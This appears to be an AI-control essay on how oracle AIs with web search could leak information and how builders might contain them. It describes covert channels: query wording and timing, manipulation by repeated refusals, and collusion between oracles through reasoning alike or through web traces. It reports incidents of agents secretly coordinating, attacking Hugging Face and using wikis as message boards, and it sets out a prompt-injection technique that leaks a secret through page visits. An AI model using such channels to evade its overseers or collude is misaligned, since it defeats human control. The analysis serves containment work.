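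The post describes a way refusals could be dangerous much sooner. Its method accepts an answer only if it is good enough and belongs to a small, randomly chosen set. Dangerous answers should be rare, so the set probably contains none. But if the oracle returns nothing, the user can't tell whether the set contains no good answer or the oracle is withholding one. The user may then try a larger set. By refusing repeatedly, an oracle could get the user to enlarge the set until it included a dangerous answer.

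For a yes-or-no oracle, the builder can remove the third option by having the software show "no" whenever the oracle hasn't answered by the deadline. People would then learn less from a "no", but the oracle would again be limited to sending one bit.

None of this controls when the oracle sends its requests. Even if the builder fixes the words of every search, the timing can still carry information, which reaches the search company long before the operator sees the answer. The builder could remove that information by making the software send a request every five minutes, using a dummy request whenever the oracle has nothing to ask. But the oracle's requests would still go out and bring back results before the reward, so a fixed schedule wouldn't have prevented the trick with the newspaper's list.

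### Many requests for one reward

The low-bandwidth oracle, which picks its answer from a short approved list, never had BoMAI's timing guarantee, because people can act on its answer and affect the outcome before the reward is settled. Armstrong and O'Rourke end its reward with the episode for a different reason, which is to ensure that it gains nothing by spreading a plan over several questions.

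An oracle with a search tool can spread a plan across the requests it makes while answering a single question. If it sends fifty requests before it answers, they all contribute to the same reward, so it has a reason to combine messages that would be harmless individually. Ending the episode when it answers doesn't prevent this, because the requests have already been sent.

A builder could instead end the episode after every request and have a person grade each query before it goes out. The oracle would then have no reason to use one query to prepare for another. But it would also lose the benefit of searching in steps, unless the grader could recognise when a query was worth sending only for the later queries it made possible.

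## What changes when several oracles use the same web?

When several oracles use the same web, one can read what another's requests left there, so running them separately no longer isolates them. Even without a search tool, using more than one oracle can undo the guarantees.

### Two short answers that add up

Suppose a user trusts any message of up to 5 bits, but her question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke considered what happens if she asks one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5.

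Each oracle picks from a list $L$ of 32 entries, and she has checked all 32. But she will read a pair of entries, one from each oracle, and there are $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ possible pairs. This set of pairs, $L \times L$, can contain a dangerous message even if $L$ doesn't, just as two household cleaners can each be safe alone but give off a poisonous gas when mixed.

Whether the oracles can exploit this depends on when she can check their work. If she can't tell whether the first half is right until she has the second, neither oracle has received its reward yet when she reads the combined message. If the message persuades her to release them, both get more reward than they would have for honest answers.

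But suppose she is looking for a faulty room among 1,024, and the first five bits name one of 32 wings. She can have an electrician test that wing, then reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second. The first oracle can't gain from anything the second one adds, so it has no reason to send half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that break into parts people can check one at a time.

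### Asking again after an erasure

A counterfactual oracle earns reward only when a random draw hides its answer from people. When that happens, the user still wants an answer and may be tempted to ask a second oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke rule out.

$E_1$ and $E_2$ are the events in which the draws hide the first and second oracles' forecasts. The user wants to know $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E_1, E_2)$, the expected value of $F$ if nobody reads either forecast. But if the first oracle predicts that she will ask the second, it will report $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E_1)$, which includes people's reaction to the second oracle's forecast.

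In their example of the 26 companies, one company makes 6 if nobody reads a forecast and 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. If people read that forecast of 6 from the second oracle, the first oracle learns to forecast 7.8. If people also turn to the first oracle whenever the second one's answer is hidden, the second oracle then learns to forecast $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 7.8 = 8.88$. As the two keep learning from each other's effects, their forecasts climb towards 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was supposed to avoid.

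This could happen even if nobody asked twice. Two banks might each build an oracle to forecast the same share price, with a separate random draw deciding whether each forecast is hidden. When one bank's forecast was hidden, traders would usually still read the other's. The banks could prevent this by sharing one draw, so that both forecasts were hidden together, but they would have to know about each other's oracles.

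### Cooperation without contact

Armstrong later argued that oracles could help each other without exchanging anything at all, provided they reason in similar ways.

The idea comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A player who considers only what their choice causes will betray, because that choice can't affect the other player's. But if the opponent is an exact copy of the player, either both will cooperate or both will betray. As Oesterheld explains in a paper on cooperation between distant civilisations, some decision theorists conclude that we should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent, because this makes it more likely that the opponent cooperates too. Douglas Hofstadter called this idea superrationality.

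Suppose one counterfactual oracle forecasts share prices and another forecasts wheat yields. Neither earns a reward when people read its answer. But the share-price oracle could use that answer to get people to build a hostile AI system, which would then control the harvest so that the wheat oracle's hidden forecast came true. The wheat oracle could do the same for the share-price oracle's hidden forecast. Each would give up no reward by helping the other, and in exchange would get help when its own answer is hidden and it can earn a reward.

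If each draw hides one answer in a hundred, people will read the wheat oracle's answer in 99 per cent of the cases in which the share-price oracle can earn a reward. So the help would nearly always arrive when it could affect that reward.

A low-bandwidth oracle can only pick its answers from a short approved list, so one alone couldn't send the design of a hostile system. But many of them could send a few bits each. If people built the system from the combined message, it could give all the oracles the maximum reward, provided it did so before their episodes ended.

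Whether superrational oracles would do this would depend on how they make decisions, what earns them reward and what precautions people take, and Armstrong didn't claim it was inevitable. Coordinating would also be hard, because each oracle has to predict the other's reasoning and they have to settle on messages that work together without discussing them. If several pairs of messages would work equally well, they might not choose the same pair.

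### Replies to the argument

One response is to build oracles that consider only what their answers cause, which the forum post *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls causal oracles. Two causal oracles that choose independently would have no reason to start the exchange.

But a builder may control only one of the oracles. Armstrong imagined a share-price oracle that reasons causally, can read the wheat oracle's code, and sees that the wheat oracle is committed to sending its manipulative message. The hostile system would then control share prices and reward the share-price oracle only if it also sent a manipulative message, so sending one would be its best choice even by ordinary causal reasoning.

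A reader of Armstrong's argument described a version in which the oracles don't act strategically. Each oracle simulates the world without itself and reports what happens there. But the wheat oracle's simulated world still contains the share-price oracle, which is also simulating a world without itself. Both could report numbers that encode the same hostile program, and each oracle would be correctly predicting what would happen if it were switched off. Short episodes and causal reasoning wouldn't prevent this.

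The reader suggested using logical counterfactuals, which suppose that a computation has a particular output everywhere it is run. The wheat oracle would suppose that its algorithm outputs nothing, both in its own box and in every simulation of it. In that imagined world, the share-price oracle also finds that the wheat oracle outputs nothing. With no other oracle to cooperate with, the share-price oracle behaves like a single counterfactual oracle. The same step reduces three oracles to two, so by induction any number should be safe.

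A commenter objected that this assumes the other oracle knows about the missing output. The reader answered that the oracle could search its simulated world for every computation with the same structure as itself and delete the results. The reader compared this to simulating a world in which the millionth digit of pi was always 7. Maths books in that world would print the 7 and include it when counting the 7s in pi.

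The reader admitted that such a computation might be hard to define formally. This seems to me a serious gap, because other oracles may predict this one using rough shortcuts that don't share its structure, and the search would miss those shortcuts.

Armstrong's own remedy has two steps. The oracle first supposes that its algorithm gives a harmless default answer everywhere, and works out how the other oracle would respond. Since the default offers no help, the other oracle has no reason to answer dishonestly. The first oracle then treats that honest answer as fixed and picks its own best answer, which is also honest. An oracle that reasons like this turns down every deal, but another oracle could still fool it by pretending that its manipulative message was inevitable.

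For low-bandwidth oracles, the remedy works only if they answer simultaneously and in isolation. Even causal oracles can collude if one sees another's answer before choosing its own, because the earlier answer affects the later one.

### What one search leaves for the next

Oracles that search the same web can pass information to each other. This happens when one oracle's query changes something that another's later search picks up. The oracles don't need to reason alike or know about each other.

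Anthropic came across a mild case while testing agents on difficult web research questions. The forum post *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents?* reports that some commercial websites automatically turned search queries into permanent pages that search engines could list, so later agents could find traces of earlier agents' searches. One agent correctly worked out that several others had already run searches for the same puzzle.

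This is a more direct route than a site owner's search statistics, because nobody has to read the query or decide to act on it. The pages didn't necessarily contain answers, but a query can reveal what an earlier agent suspected or how it had broken down the question. It is unclear whether this changed what later agents did. According to the post, Anthropic didn't give enough detail to tell whether agents that saw the traces settled on the same searches sooner.

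The post also suggests that such pages could become focal points, which agents converge on without prior agreement. That would make Armstrong's scenario easier to bring about, because oracles that couldn't settle on matching messages by reasoning alone might find a suggestion on a page.

### The Hugging Face agents

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents communicated much more directly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Together, they reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone.

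Some agents also ran experiments that risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. The oracle designs assume that a system cares only about its own reward in the current episode, and such a system would have no reason to take that risk. But some of the agents believed their own attempts were already spoiled, so they had little to lose, which weakens this evidence against the assumption.

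METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis of over a thousand long transcripts to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their account of why the agents they studied acted as they did is therefore less certain than the message count, which comes from a copy of the message board.

These agents differed from oracles in several ways. They could run code, and their task was to break into software rather than answer a question. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to test the models' full capabilities. Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, which gave them a reason to cheat. They also communicated through a system inside OpenAI, not over the public web. The incident therefore gives little reason to think that oracles would collude, but it is good evidence that a builder can be wrong about whether its runs are isolated.

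### Answers left on a German wiki

On 4 September 2026, researchers reported a case closer to an oracle's work. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most on a German-language wiki that people had almost stopped using. The agents' task was to look up answers to a series of timed questions. The researchers believe the agents were meant to read the internet but not write to it, and found a way to write using their read access.

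According to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026), agents that received a question early sometimes posted answers that later agents used when they got the same question. Information from earlier runs thus reached later ones through the web.

The researchers inferred that the agents were OpenAI's from their names, internet addresses and other evidence. OpenAI confirmed the next day that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, as Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reported. The researchers saw only the agents' posts, not their reasoning, and couldn't tell whether the task was part of training or testing. They think these agents were probably separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face.

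Like the Hugging Face agents, the wiki agents had more than a search tool. They could run commands and install software, so a system that could only search and follow existing links might not have done the same. But the wiki agents were doing ordinary web research, and that task was enough to give them a use for one another's answers.

### Which precautions still work

Running oracles one at a time no longer isolates them when they use the same web. The user checks the first oracle's answer, but nobody checks what its requests have left on the web, and those traces remain after the oracle is shut down. A later oracle whose answer can carry only five bits might then build on a much longer message from an earlier one.

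Part of the precaution still works. Once a causal oracle's reward is final, it gains nothing from what later oracles do, so it has no reason to leave messages for them. Any trace it leaves should be a by-product of its own search. But the builder would be relying on the oracle's motives, and the wiki agents did pass answers on to later agents, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish.

Counterfactual oracles lose more of their protection. In Armstrong's analysis, causal ones don't collude even if they answer one after another, because their answers affect the world only when people read them, and in that case the oracles get no reward. But web queries go out even when the answer stays hidden, so an oracle could get more reward if its query led another oracle to do something that made the outcome easier to predict.

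A query could also undo the erasure of an oracle's answer. If an oracle included its forecast in a query and a website turned the query into a page, a second oracle might find the forecast and repeat it to its users. Sharing one random draw between the oracles would prevent this only if the draw also hid the second oracle's answer. A rule against asking the same question twice wouldn't help if the second oracle was answering a different question.

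The limit on a single answer still holds however many oracles are running, but the total information they can send grows with their number. If 1,200 oracles each gave a one-bit answer, they could together send 1,200 bits, about as much as 1,200 characters of ordinary English.

If someone found a workable definition of logical counterfactuals, they could still stop oracles from cooperating merely because they reason alike. But they wouldn't remove a page that another oracle's query had actually created. A builder also can't avoid such pages by scheduling its own oracles carefully, because other companies' systems search the same sites.

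## How could an oracle look things up without sending information out?

An oracle can look things up without sending information out if it searches a copy of the documents stored inside the system's boundary, or if someone else decides what to request from the live web. Both arrangements can restore all three guarantees, but the oracle's answers get worse when the facts are very recent or take several searches to find.

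These designs change the search tool and leave the oracle's reward alone.

### Searching a stored copy

In frozen retrieval, the builder copies a large collection of pages onto disks inside the boundary, adds a search program and cuts the connection. The oracle can then send that program any number of queries. A 100-character query can still carry 600 bits, but those bits only pass from one program inside the boundary to another.

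This restores the capacity guarantee, because only the answer leaves the system. It restores the incentive guarantee, because no query can change the outcome that a counterfactual oracle is forecasting. It also restores the timing guarantee, because nothing the oracle does can reach the outside world and come back before the reward is final.

*Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) describes a working tool of this kind. An agent searches a stored collection of Wikipedia and a sample of the web, and gets back titles, web addresses, dates and short excerpts. The software saves the full text of each result. When the agent opens a page, the software reads the saved text instead of contacting the page's server. The agent can't open any page that an earlier search in the same run didn't return.

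Storage isn't much of an obstacle. ClimbMix, one of the largest collections that researchers have used to test search agents, has 553 million documents. According to *CMASS* (2026), it contains 400 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 1.6 terabytes of plain text, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The search program's index would take up additional space.

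### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

The closest thing to frozen retrieval in a widely used product is Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts in June. It limits browsing to pages that OpenAI has already stored, so that no live request leaves the company's network. It also turns off deep research (the feature that searches at length and writes a report), agent mode and file downloads.

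OpenAI built Lockdown Mode to stop outsiders from extracting users' data. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page (prompt injection), and a model that reads the page may follow them and send the user's secrets to the attacker's server. Lockdown Mode blocks the sending, but the hidden instructions can still reach the model in a cached page and distort its answer.

For that purpose, it makes sense to draw the boundary around OpenAI's whole network, because the attacker is outside it. An oracle needs a much tighter boundary, because its queries would otherwise reach a large company's systems, where staff and many other programs might respond to them. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, also says that the setting doesn't change whether the company may use conversations to improve its models. If the company does use them, the oracle's words could influence a later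 model.

Developers outside OpenAI can also use cached search. Their software gets live web access by default, but a setting called "external_web_access" can restrict it to cached and indexed results, according to the tidyverse documentation for one programming tool. If another company built an oracle this way, its queries would not reach the websites, but they would still leave the company's systems and go to OpenAI in full.

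### Logs, refreshes and missing pages

Even when the collection is inside a tight boundary, the oracle's queries can carry information out if somebody reads them. Suppose the search program logs every query, and an engineer reads the log to find out why an answer was poor. The log is then in effect a second answer from the oracle, with up to 600 bits in each full-length line.

Deleting the search log would prevent it from leaking information, but would also destroy the best record of how the oracle reached its answer. A builder could instead seal the log until the reward is final, which would protect the timing guarantee but not the capacity guarantee. For a counterfactual oracle, the random draw that hides the answer would have to hide the log too. Software could also count the queries and report only a rough total. The engineer would learn less, but the total would carry only a few bits.

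Information can also leak out if queries affect which pages the builder updates. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, which describes cached search for organisations, lists a page's popularity as one factor that can affect how soon OpenAI refreshes it. Rarely accessed pages may be out of date or missing. OpenAI doesn't explain whether ChatGPT's own searches count towards popularity.

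If searches affected which pages OpenAI's crawler visits first, an oracle could search repeatedly for one page out of 1,000, and the crawler, the program that collects pages, might then visit that page before the others. The choice of page would carry about 10 bits to the outside world. This channel would be very weak, because the site would only receive a routine crawler visit, but a guarantee about how much information the oracle sends out has to include it.

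*OpenAI is quietly building a hidden cached index for ChatGPT Search* (Berry, 2025) reports that searches restricted to ChatGPT's cache triggered no visits to the websites themselves. However, a page that ChatGPT fetched live for a user could later appear in the cache. Berry writes for a firm that sells search-tracking services, and his results come from one outsider's tests of a system that may have changed since. If they are right, a cache-only search sends nothing to websites, but other people's live searches affect what it can find. An oracle with live access could therefore leave messages for one without it.

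The builder can close both routes by refreshing the whole collection on a fixed date, from a list of pages that doesn't depend on anyone's queries. A collection made before AI agents had web access would also contain no messages from them, but it would already be out of date.

People can reopen the outgoing channel by fetching pages for the oracle. When a page is missing from the cache, OpenAI suggests that the user upload it or paste in the text, and ChatGPT may ask for it. This is sensible for an assistant, but an oracle that can ask for any of a billion pages sends about 30 bits of information with each request, and the person who fetches the page makes the live request on its behalf. A strict builder would count such requests as part of the answer, or have the software report only that the search found nothing.

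### How good are answers from a fixed collection?

Search agents do very well on fixed collections that contain the evidence they need. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) took 830 questions from an OpenAI test of hard-to-find facts and built a collection of 100,195 web documents around them. GPT-5 answered 70.1 per cent correctly. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) later reported 94.9 per cent for GPT-5.4 with a search tool that returns short, relevant excerpts.

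In the same work, a smaller model that specialises in research answered 4.6 per cent of the questions from memory and 80.1 per cent when it could look things up in the stored documents, which required no live requests.

But Chen and colleagues kept a question only if human checkers could confirm that the collected documents supported its answer. The scores therefore measure how well a system searches a collection that contains the answer. An oracle's builder would have to copy the documents before knowing the questions, so some answers might be missing.

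ClimbMix is a better test of this, because nobody gathered it with these questions in mind. GPT-5.4 answered 39 of 57 questions (68.4 per cent) correctly using that collection. Even this figure is inflated, because other researchers had kept only the questions for which they found evidence in ClimbMix for every step of the answer. Only 57 questions remained, which suggests that ClimbMix's half a billion documents still lack the evidence for many obscure facts. But the researchers' checks were strict and probably removed some questions that the collection could answer, so the number remaining doesn't measure its coverage.

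With a collection of 6 million Wikipedia articles, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 51.3 per cent of a different set of 232 questions. The questions differ too much for these figures to show how collection size affects accuracy.

None of these tests compared frozen search with live search, but *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did. It tested four older models on the same tasks with live web access and with saved pages.

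| Model | Test | Live score | Frozen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Web search | 24.5 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Web search | 71.0 | 78.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Research tasks | 26.3 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | Research tasks | 30.6 | 68.3 |

Frozen search did better than live search every time. On the live web, some pages had disappeared, some sites blocked the software and sent back empty or garbled text, and others returned so many adverts that they filled the space the model had for reading. A builder could fix these problems once, before storing the pages.

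The comparison shows that an unchanging collection needn't make a model search badly, but not that frozen search is better in general. Zhu and colleagues made the saved collection by copying the tests' own reference sources and checking the copies by hand, so it contained the right pages. They also warn against attributing the gaps to the live web.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful. Some of that loss comes from OpenAI's choice of what to block, not from the use of cached pages. In the tests by Vuong and colleagues, GPT-5.4 searched between 17 and 42 times per question on average, entirely within stored collections. A builder could therefore offer an oracle something like deep research without live requests.

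Stored pages are a poorer substitute for live search when a question needs recent information. OpenAI recommends cached search for research on stable subjects, but advises against it for finding the latest information, reading pages that change constantly, or proving what a page said at a particular time. An oracle with a month-old collection could explain how a CCR8 drug works but might miss a trial that began last week.

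### Live pages at known addresses

A builder who needs fresh pages could let the oracle open them live, but only at addresses that someone else has already published. ChatGPT follows a similar rule, which OpenAI described in a January 2026 post.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a safeguard for when ChatGPT opens web pages by itself. A crawler with no access to users' conversations records public web addresses. Before ChatGPT opens a page, software checks whether the crawler has recorded that exact address. If so, the page loads. Otherwise, the software tells ChatGPT to try another site or warns the user.

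The reasoning behind the rule is that an address that already existed independently of a conversation is much less likely to contain secrets from it. OpenAI considered allowing only well-known sites instead, but many legitimate sites automatically forward visitors elsewhere, so a link to a trusted site can lead to an attacker's.

For an oracle, the rule turns free text into a choice from a list. If the crawler has recorded a billion addresses, opening one page carries at most

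$$\log_2 10^9 \approx 29.9 \text{ bits},$$

compared with up to 48,000 bits for an address the oracle writes itself. The exact number of addresses hardly matters, since doubling the list adds only one bit.

Cutting 48,000 bits to 30 is a large improvement, but 30 bits still exceeds the whole 20-bit budget used earlier as an example. Opening ten pages could send out about 299 bits. One site owner would usually receive much less, because the owner of a 1,000-page site, for example, learns only which of those pages the oracle opened.

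Even so, an attacker could use a single site to leak a secret. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security blog, describes how an attacker could assign one page to each letter and digit. This takes 36 pages, and a fairly large blog probably has that many on the crawler's list already. Hidden instructions tell the model which page stands for which character, and the model spells out the secret by opening the matching pages in order. Each page it opens reveals about 5.2 bits. According to the post, OpenAI's technical paper mentions the same trick.

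The post suggests storing each page for a few minutes after the first visit, or refusing to open the same address twice in one session. Either measure would hinder an attacker who wants to spell a particular word, because most words repeat letters. They do much less to limit the amount of information the visits can carry, since ten visits among 36 pages carry up to 51.7 bits with repeats and 49.7 without. But a ban on repeats would help against an oracle that wanted to push up a page's visitor count, because the oracle could add only one visit per session.

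The known-address rule doesn't restore the incentive guarantee or the timing guarantee, because a live server still receives a request that the oracle chose. Whatever the server does next could affect a forecast or reach the oracle before its reward is final.

The limit on addresses hardly matters if the oracle writes its own search queries, because it can put information in them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that a similar safeguard covers searches in deep research. When software detects that a search would send a third party something ChatGPT learned in the conversation, it asks the user to confirm or blocks the search.

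Checking searches for private information works for a home address or a password, but an oracle can send a message without including anything from the conversation. It could search for "CCR8 trial results" to mean one thing and "CCR8 trial outcomes" to mean another. A program looking for leaked secrets would let both through, and so would most people. OpenAI warns that users who see frequent alerts can learn to click through them without thinking.

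A crawler that has recorded a page's address can usually save the page too, and the oracle can then read the saved copy without making a live request. An oracle therefore needs the known-address rule only for pages that change too quickly for a saved copy to be useful.

### Queries the oracle doesn't write

An oracle can also get fresh pages without influencing the queries. Ordinary software could send the user's exact question to a search engine, download the results, and disconnect before starting the oracle. The requests to the search company and the websites would contain no information from the oracle. All three guarantees would hold, as they do for frozen retrieval, and the pages would be only minutes old. This would not protect the user's privacy any better than an ordinary search.

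The drawback is that nobody can adjust the search after reading the first results. Chen and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. When they used each complete question as a single query, the first 100 results from the best search program they tested contained 47.7 per cent of the supporting evidence. When GPT-5 wrote its own queries, it sent about 22 per question and saw five results each time. It found 79 per cent of the evidence in roughly the same number of results.

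A builder can make up for some of this by downloading more. The first 1,000 results contained 76.7 per cent of the evidence, nearly as much as GPT-5 found. Incoming pages don't count against a limit on what leaves, and the oracle could search those 1,000 pages inside the boundary with unrestricted queries.

This would work less well on the open web. A thousand documents are 1 per cent of Chen and colleagues' collection but a tiny fraction of all web pages. When they added nearly 10 million other documents, the first 1,000 results contained only 64.2 per cent of the original evidence, though some of the new documents may have contained the same facts, which this measure doesn't count. But the questions were deliberately difficult puzzles. For a simple question, such as whether any CCR8 drug has reached a late-stage trial, one query would probably find most of what the oracle needed.

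People could also write several queries in advance, or leave that to a weaker AI system that sees only the question. The guarantees would then depend on the weaker system having no plans of its own, which may be easier to believe. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested a related split as a defence against prompt injection. Separating the part of an agent that plans from the part that reads outside text reduced leaks of a secret to zero and kept 90 per cent of the agent's usefulness. Splitting an oracle this way would help only if the builder trusted the planning part, because the part that writes the queries can put a message in them.

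If fixed queries are too limiting, the oracle can choose from templates. A template is a query with a gap, such as "late-stage trials of ___", and the oracle fills the gap from an approved list. Four templates and 32 drug names give 128 possible queries, so each query carries 7 bits. Two queries and a yes-or-no answer add up to 15 bits, which fits a 20-bit budget, but a third query would exceed it by bringing the total to 22.

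The builder must also fix the number and timing of the queries, since both can carry information. The software might send exactly two queries, at minute 0 and minute 10, and choose a random query whenever the oracle has nothing to ask.

Templates restore only the capacity guarantee. The oracle still chooses a query that reaches the outside world while it can earn reward, so the incentive and timing guarantees would hold only if none of the 128 queries had a useful effect. People could at least read all 128 beforehand and remove any that looked risky.

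### Hiding the request from the server

Private information retrieval is a family of cryptographic methods for fetching an item from a server without revealing to the server which item was fetched. The simplest version uses two servers that hold identical copies of a collection and don't share the queries they receive.

Number the pages $x_1$ to $x_N$, and suppose the oracle wants page $x_i$. Software inside the boundary picks a random set of pages $S$ and sends that list to the first server. It sends the second server the same list with one change: it removes page $i$ if it was on the list and adds it if it wasn't. Call this second list $S'$. Each server combines all the pages on its list using "exclusive or", written $\oplus$, an operation on bits under which anything combined with itself cancels out. The software then combines the two replies:

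$$\left(\bigoplus_{j \in S} x_j\right) \oplus \left(\bigoplus_{j \in S'} x_j\right) = x_i.$$

For example, if the oracle is looking up page 3 of four and the random list is pages 1 and 3, the first server returns pages 1 and 3 combined. The second server receives a list with only page 1 and returns that page. When the oracle combines the two replies, page 1 cancels out and page 3 remains.

Each server receives a completely random list, whichever page the oracle wants, so neither server alone gets any information about the oracle's choice or can react to it. Comparing the two lists would reveal the page, because it is the only difference between them. Other versions need only one server and rely on encryption instead.

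These methods were designed to keep an honest client's requests private from the server, but an oracle may not be honest. The random list uses one bit per page to record whether that page is included. If the oracle could choose the list, it could hide a half-billion-bit message in a request for one ClimbMix document, and the request would look like any other. So the builder's own software must make the random choices and accept only a page number from the oracle.

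The servers can also detect whether and when the oracle sends a request. A fixed schedule with dummy requests removes that information, as it does for templates. With both measures in place, the capacity and incentive guarantees hold again. The informal argument behind the timing guarantee also holds, because nothing outside depends on what the oracle asked for. Cohen and colleagues' theorem would still need a new proof, because replies would enter the room during the episode.

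The two-server method takes a great deal of computing. To request one ClimbMix document, an oracle would have to send each server a list of about 69 megabytes. Each server would then have to work through about half the collection, or 0.8 terabytes of text. GPT-5.4 averaged 27 searches per question on that collection. If an oracle fetched 27 documents this way to answer one question, it would upload about 3.7 gigabytes, and each server would process about 22 terabytes.

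Later methods need much shorter requests, and some reduce the work per request by preparing the collection in advance. Without such preparation, a server has to process every page the client might want, because skipping one would reveal that the client hadn't asked for it. These methods fetch a page by its number, so to search, the oracle would also need a catalogue inside the boundary or a private way of ranking pages, which would add still more work.

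Private retrieval should give answers about as good as frozen retrieval from the same collection, so a builder who can copy 1.6 terabytes would do better to copy the collection. Private retrieval makes sense when the collection is too large to copy, changes throughout the day, or belongs to someone who won't hand it over. The owner would also have to run the necessary software, which ordinary websites don't.

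### Protections designed for a cooperative model

OpenAI's measures are designed for a model that tries to serve the user but may be fooled by an outsider. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. The software checks are meant to catch the rest. An oracle design can't rely on refusals, because it has to work even if the oracle itself tries to send information out.

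Another problem is that a user can switch Lockdown Mode off for a single chat from the chat's menu. This is harmless if the user wants the protection and the attacker is a stranger. But the original worry about oracles is that they might persuade the people who read their answers, and a reader could easily agree to a request like "I could answer this properly if you turned off Lockdown Mode." An oracle's builder would have to prevent readers from turning it off.

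Some parts are still worth borrowing. Lockdown Mode blocks live browsing in software, whatever the model decides, which is the right kind of enforcement for an oracle. The crawler behind the known-address rule builds its list without seeing any conversation, and a builder could choose which pages to store in the same way. But OpenAI doesn't claim that Lockdown Mode prevents every leak, even leaks caused by outside attackers, and it lists connected apps and undiscovered techniques as remaining risks. A builder would have to retest the whole system with a model that was trying to get information out.

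The table assumes that the builder controls the software, seals the logs and allows 20 bits in total for the requests and a yes-or-no answer.

| Design | Bits out per request, at most | Capacity | Incentive | Timing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live search in the oracle's own words (100 characters) | 600 | No | No | No | None |
| Frozen collection, refreshed on fixed dates | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Missing and outdated pages |
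| Live pages at a billion known addresses | 30 | No | No | No | Refuses new or unlisted pages |
| Fixed queries, run before the oracle starts | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misses facts that take several searches |
| Choice of 128 approved queries, on a fixed schedule | 7 | Yes, for up to two requests | No | No | Few searches, limited wording |
| Private retrieval, on a fixed schedule | 0 to either server alone | Yes | Yes | Yes, informally | Heavy computing and cooperative servers |
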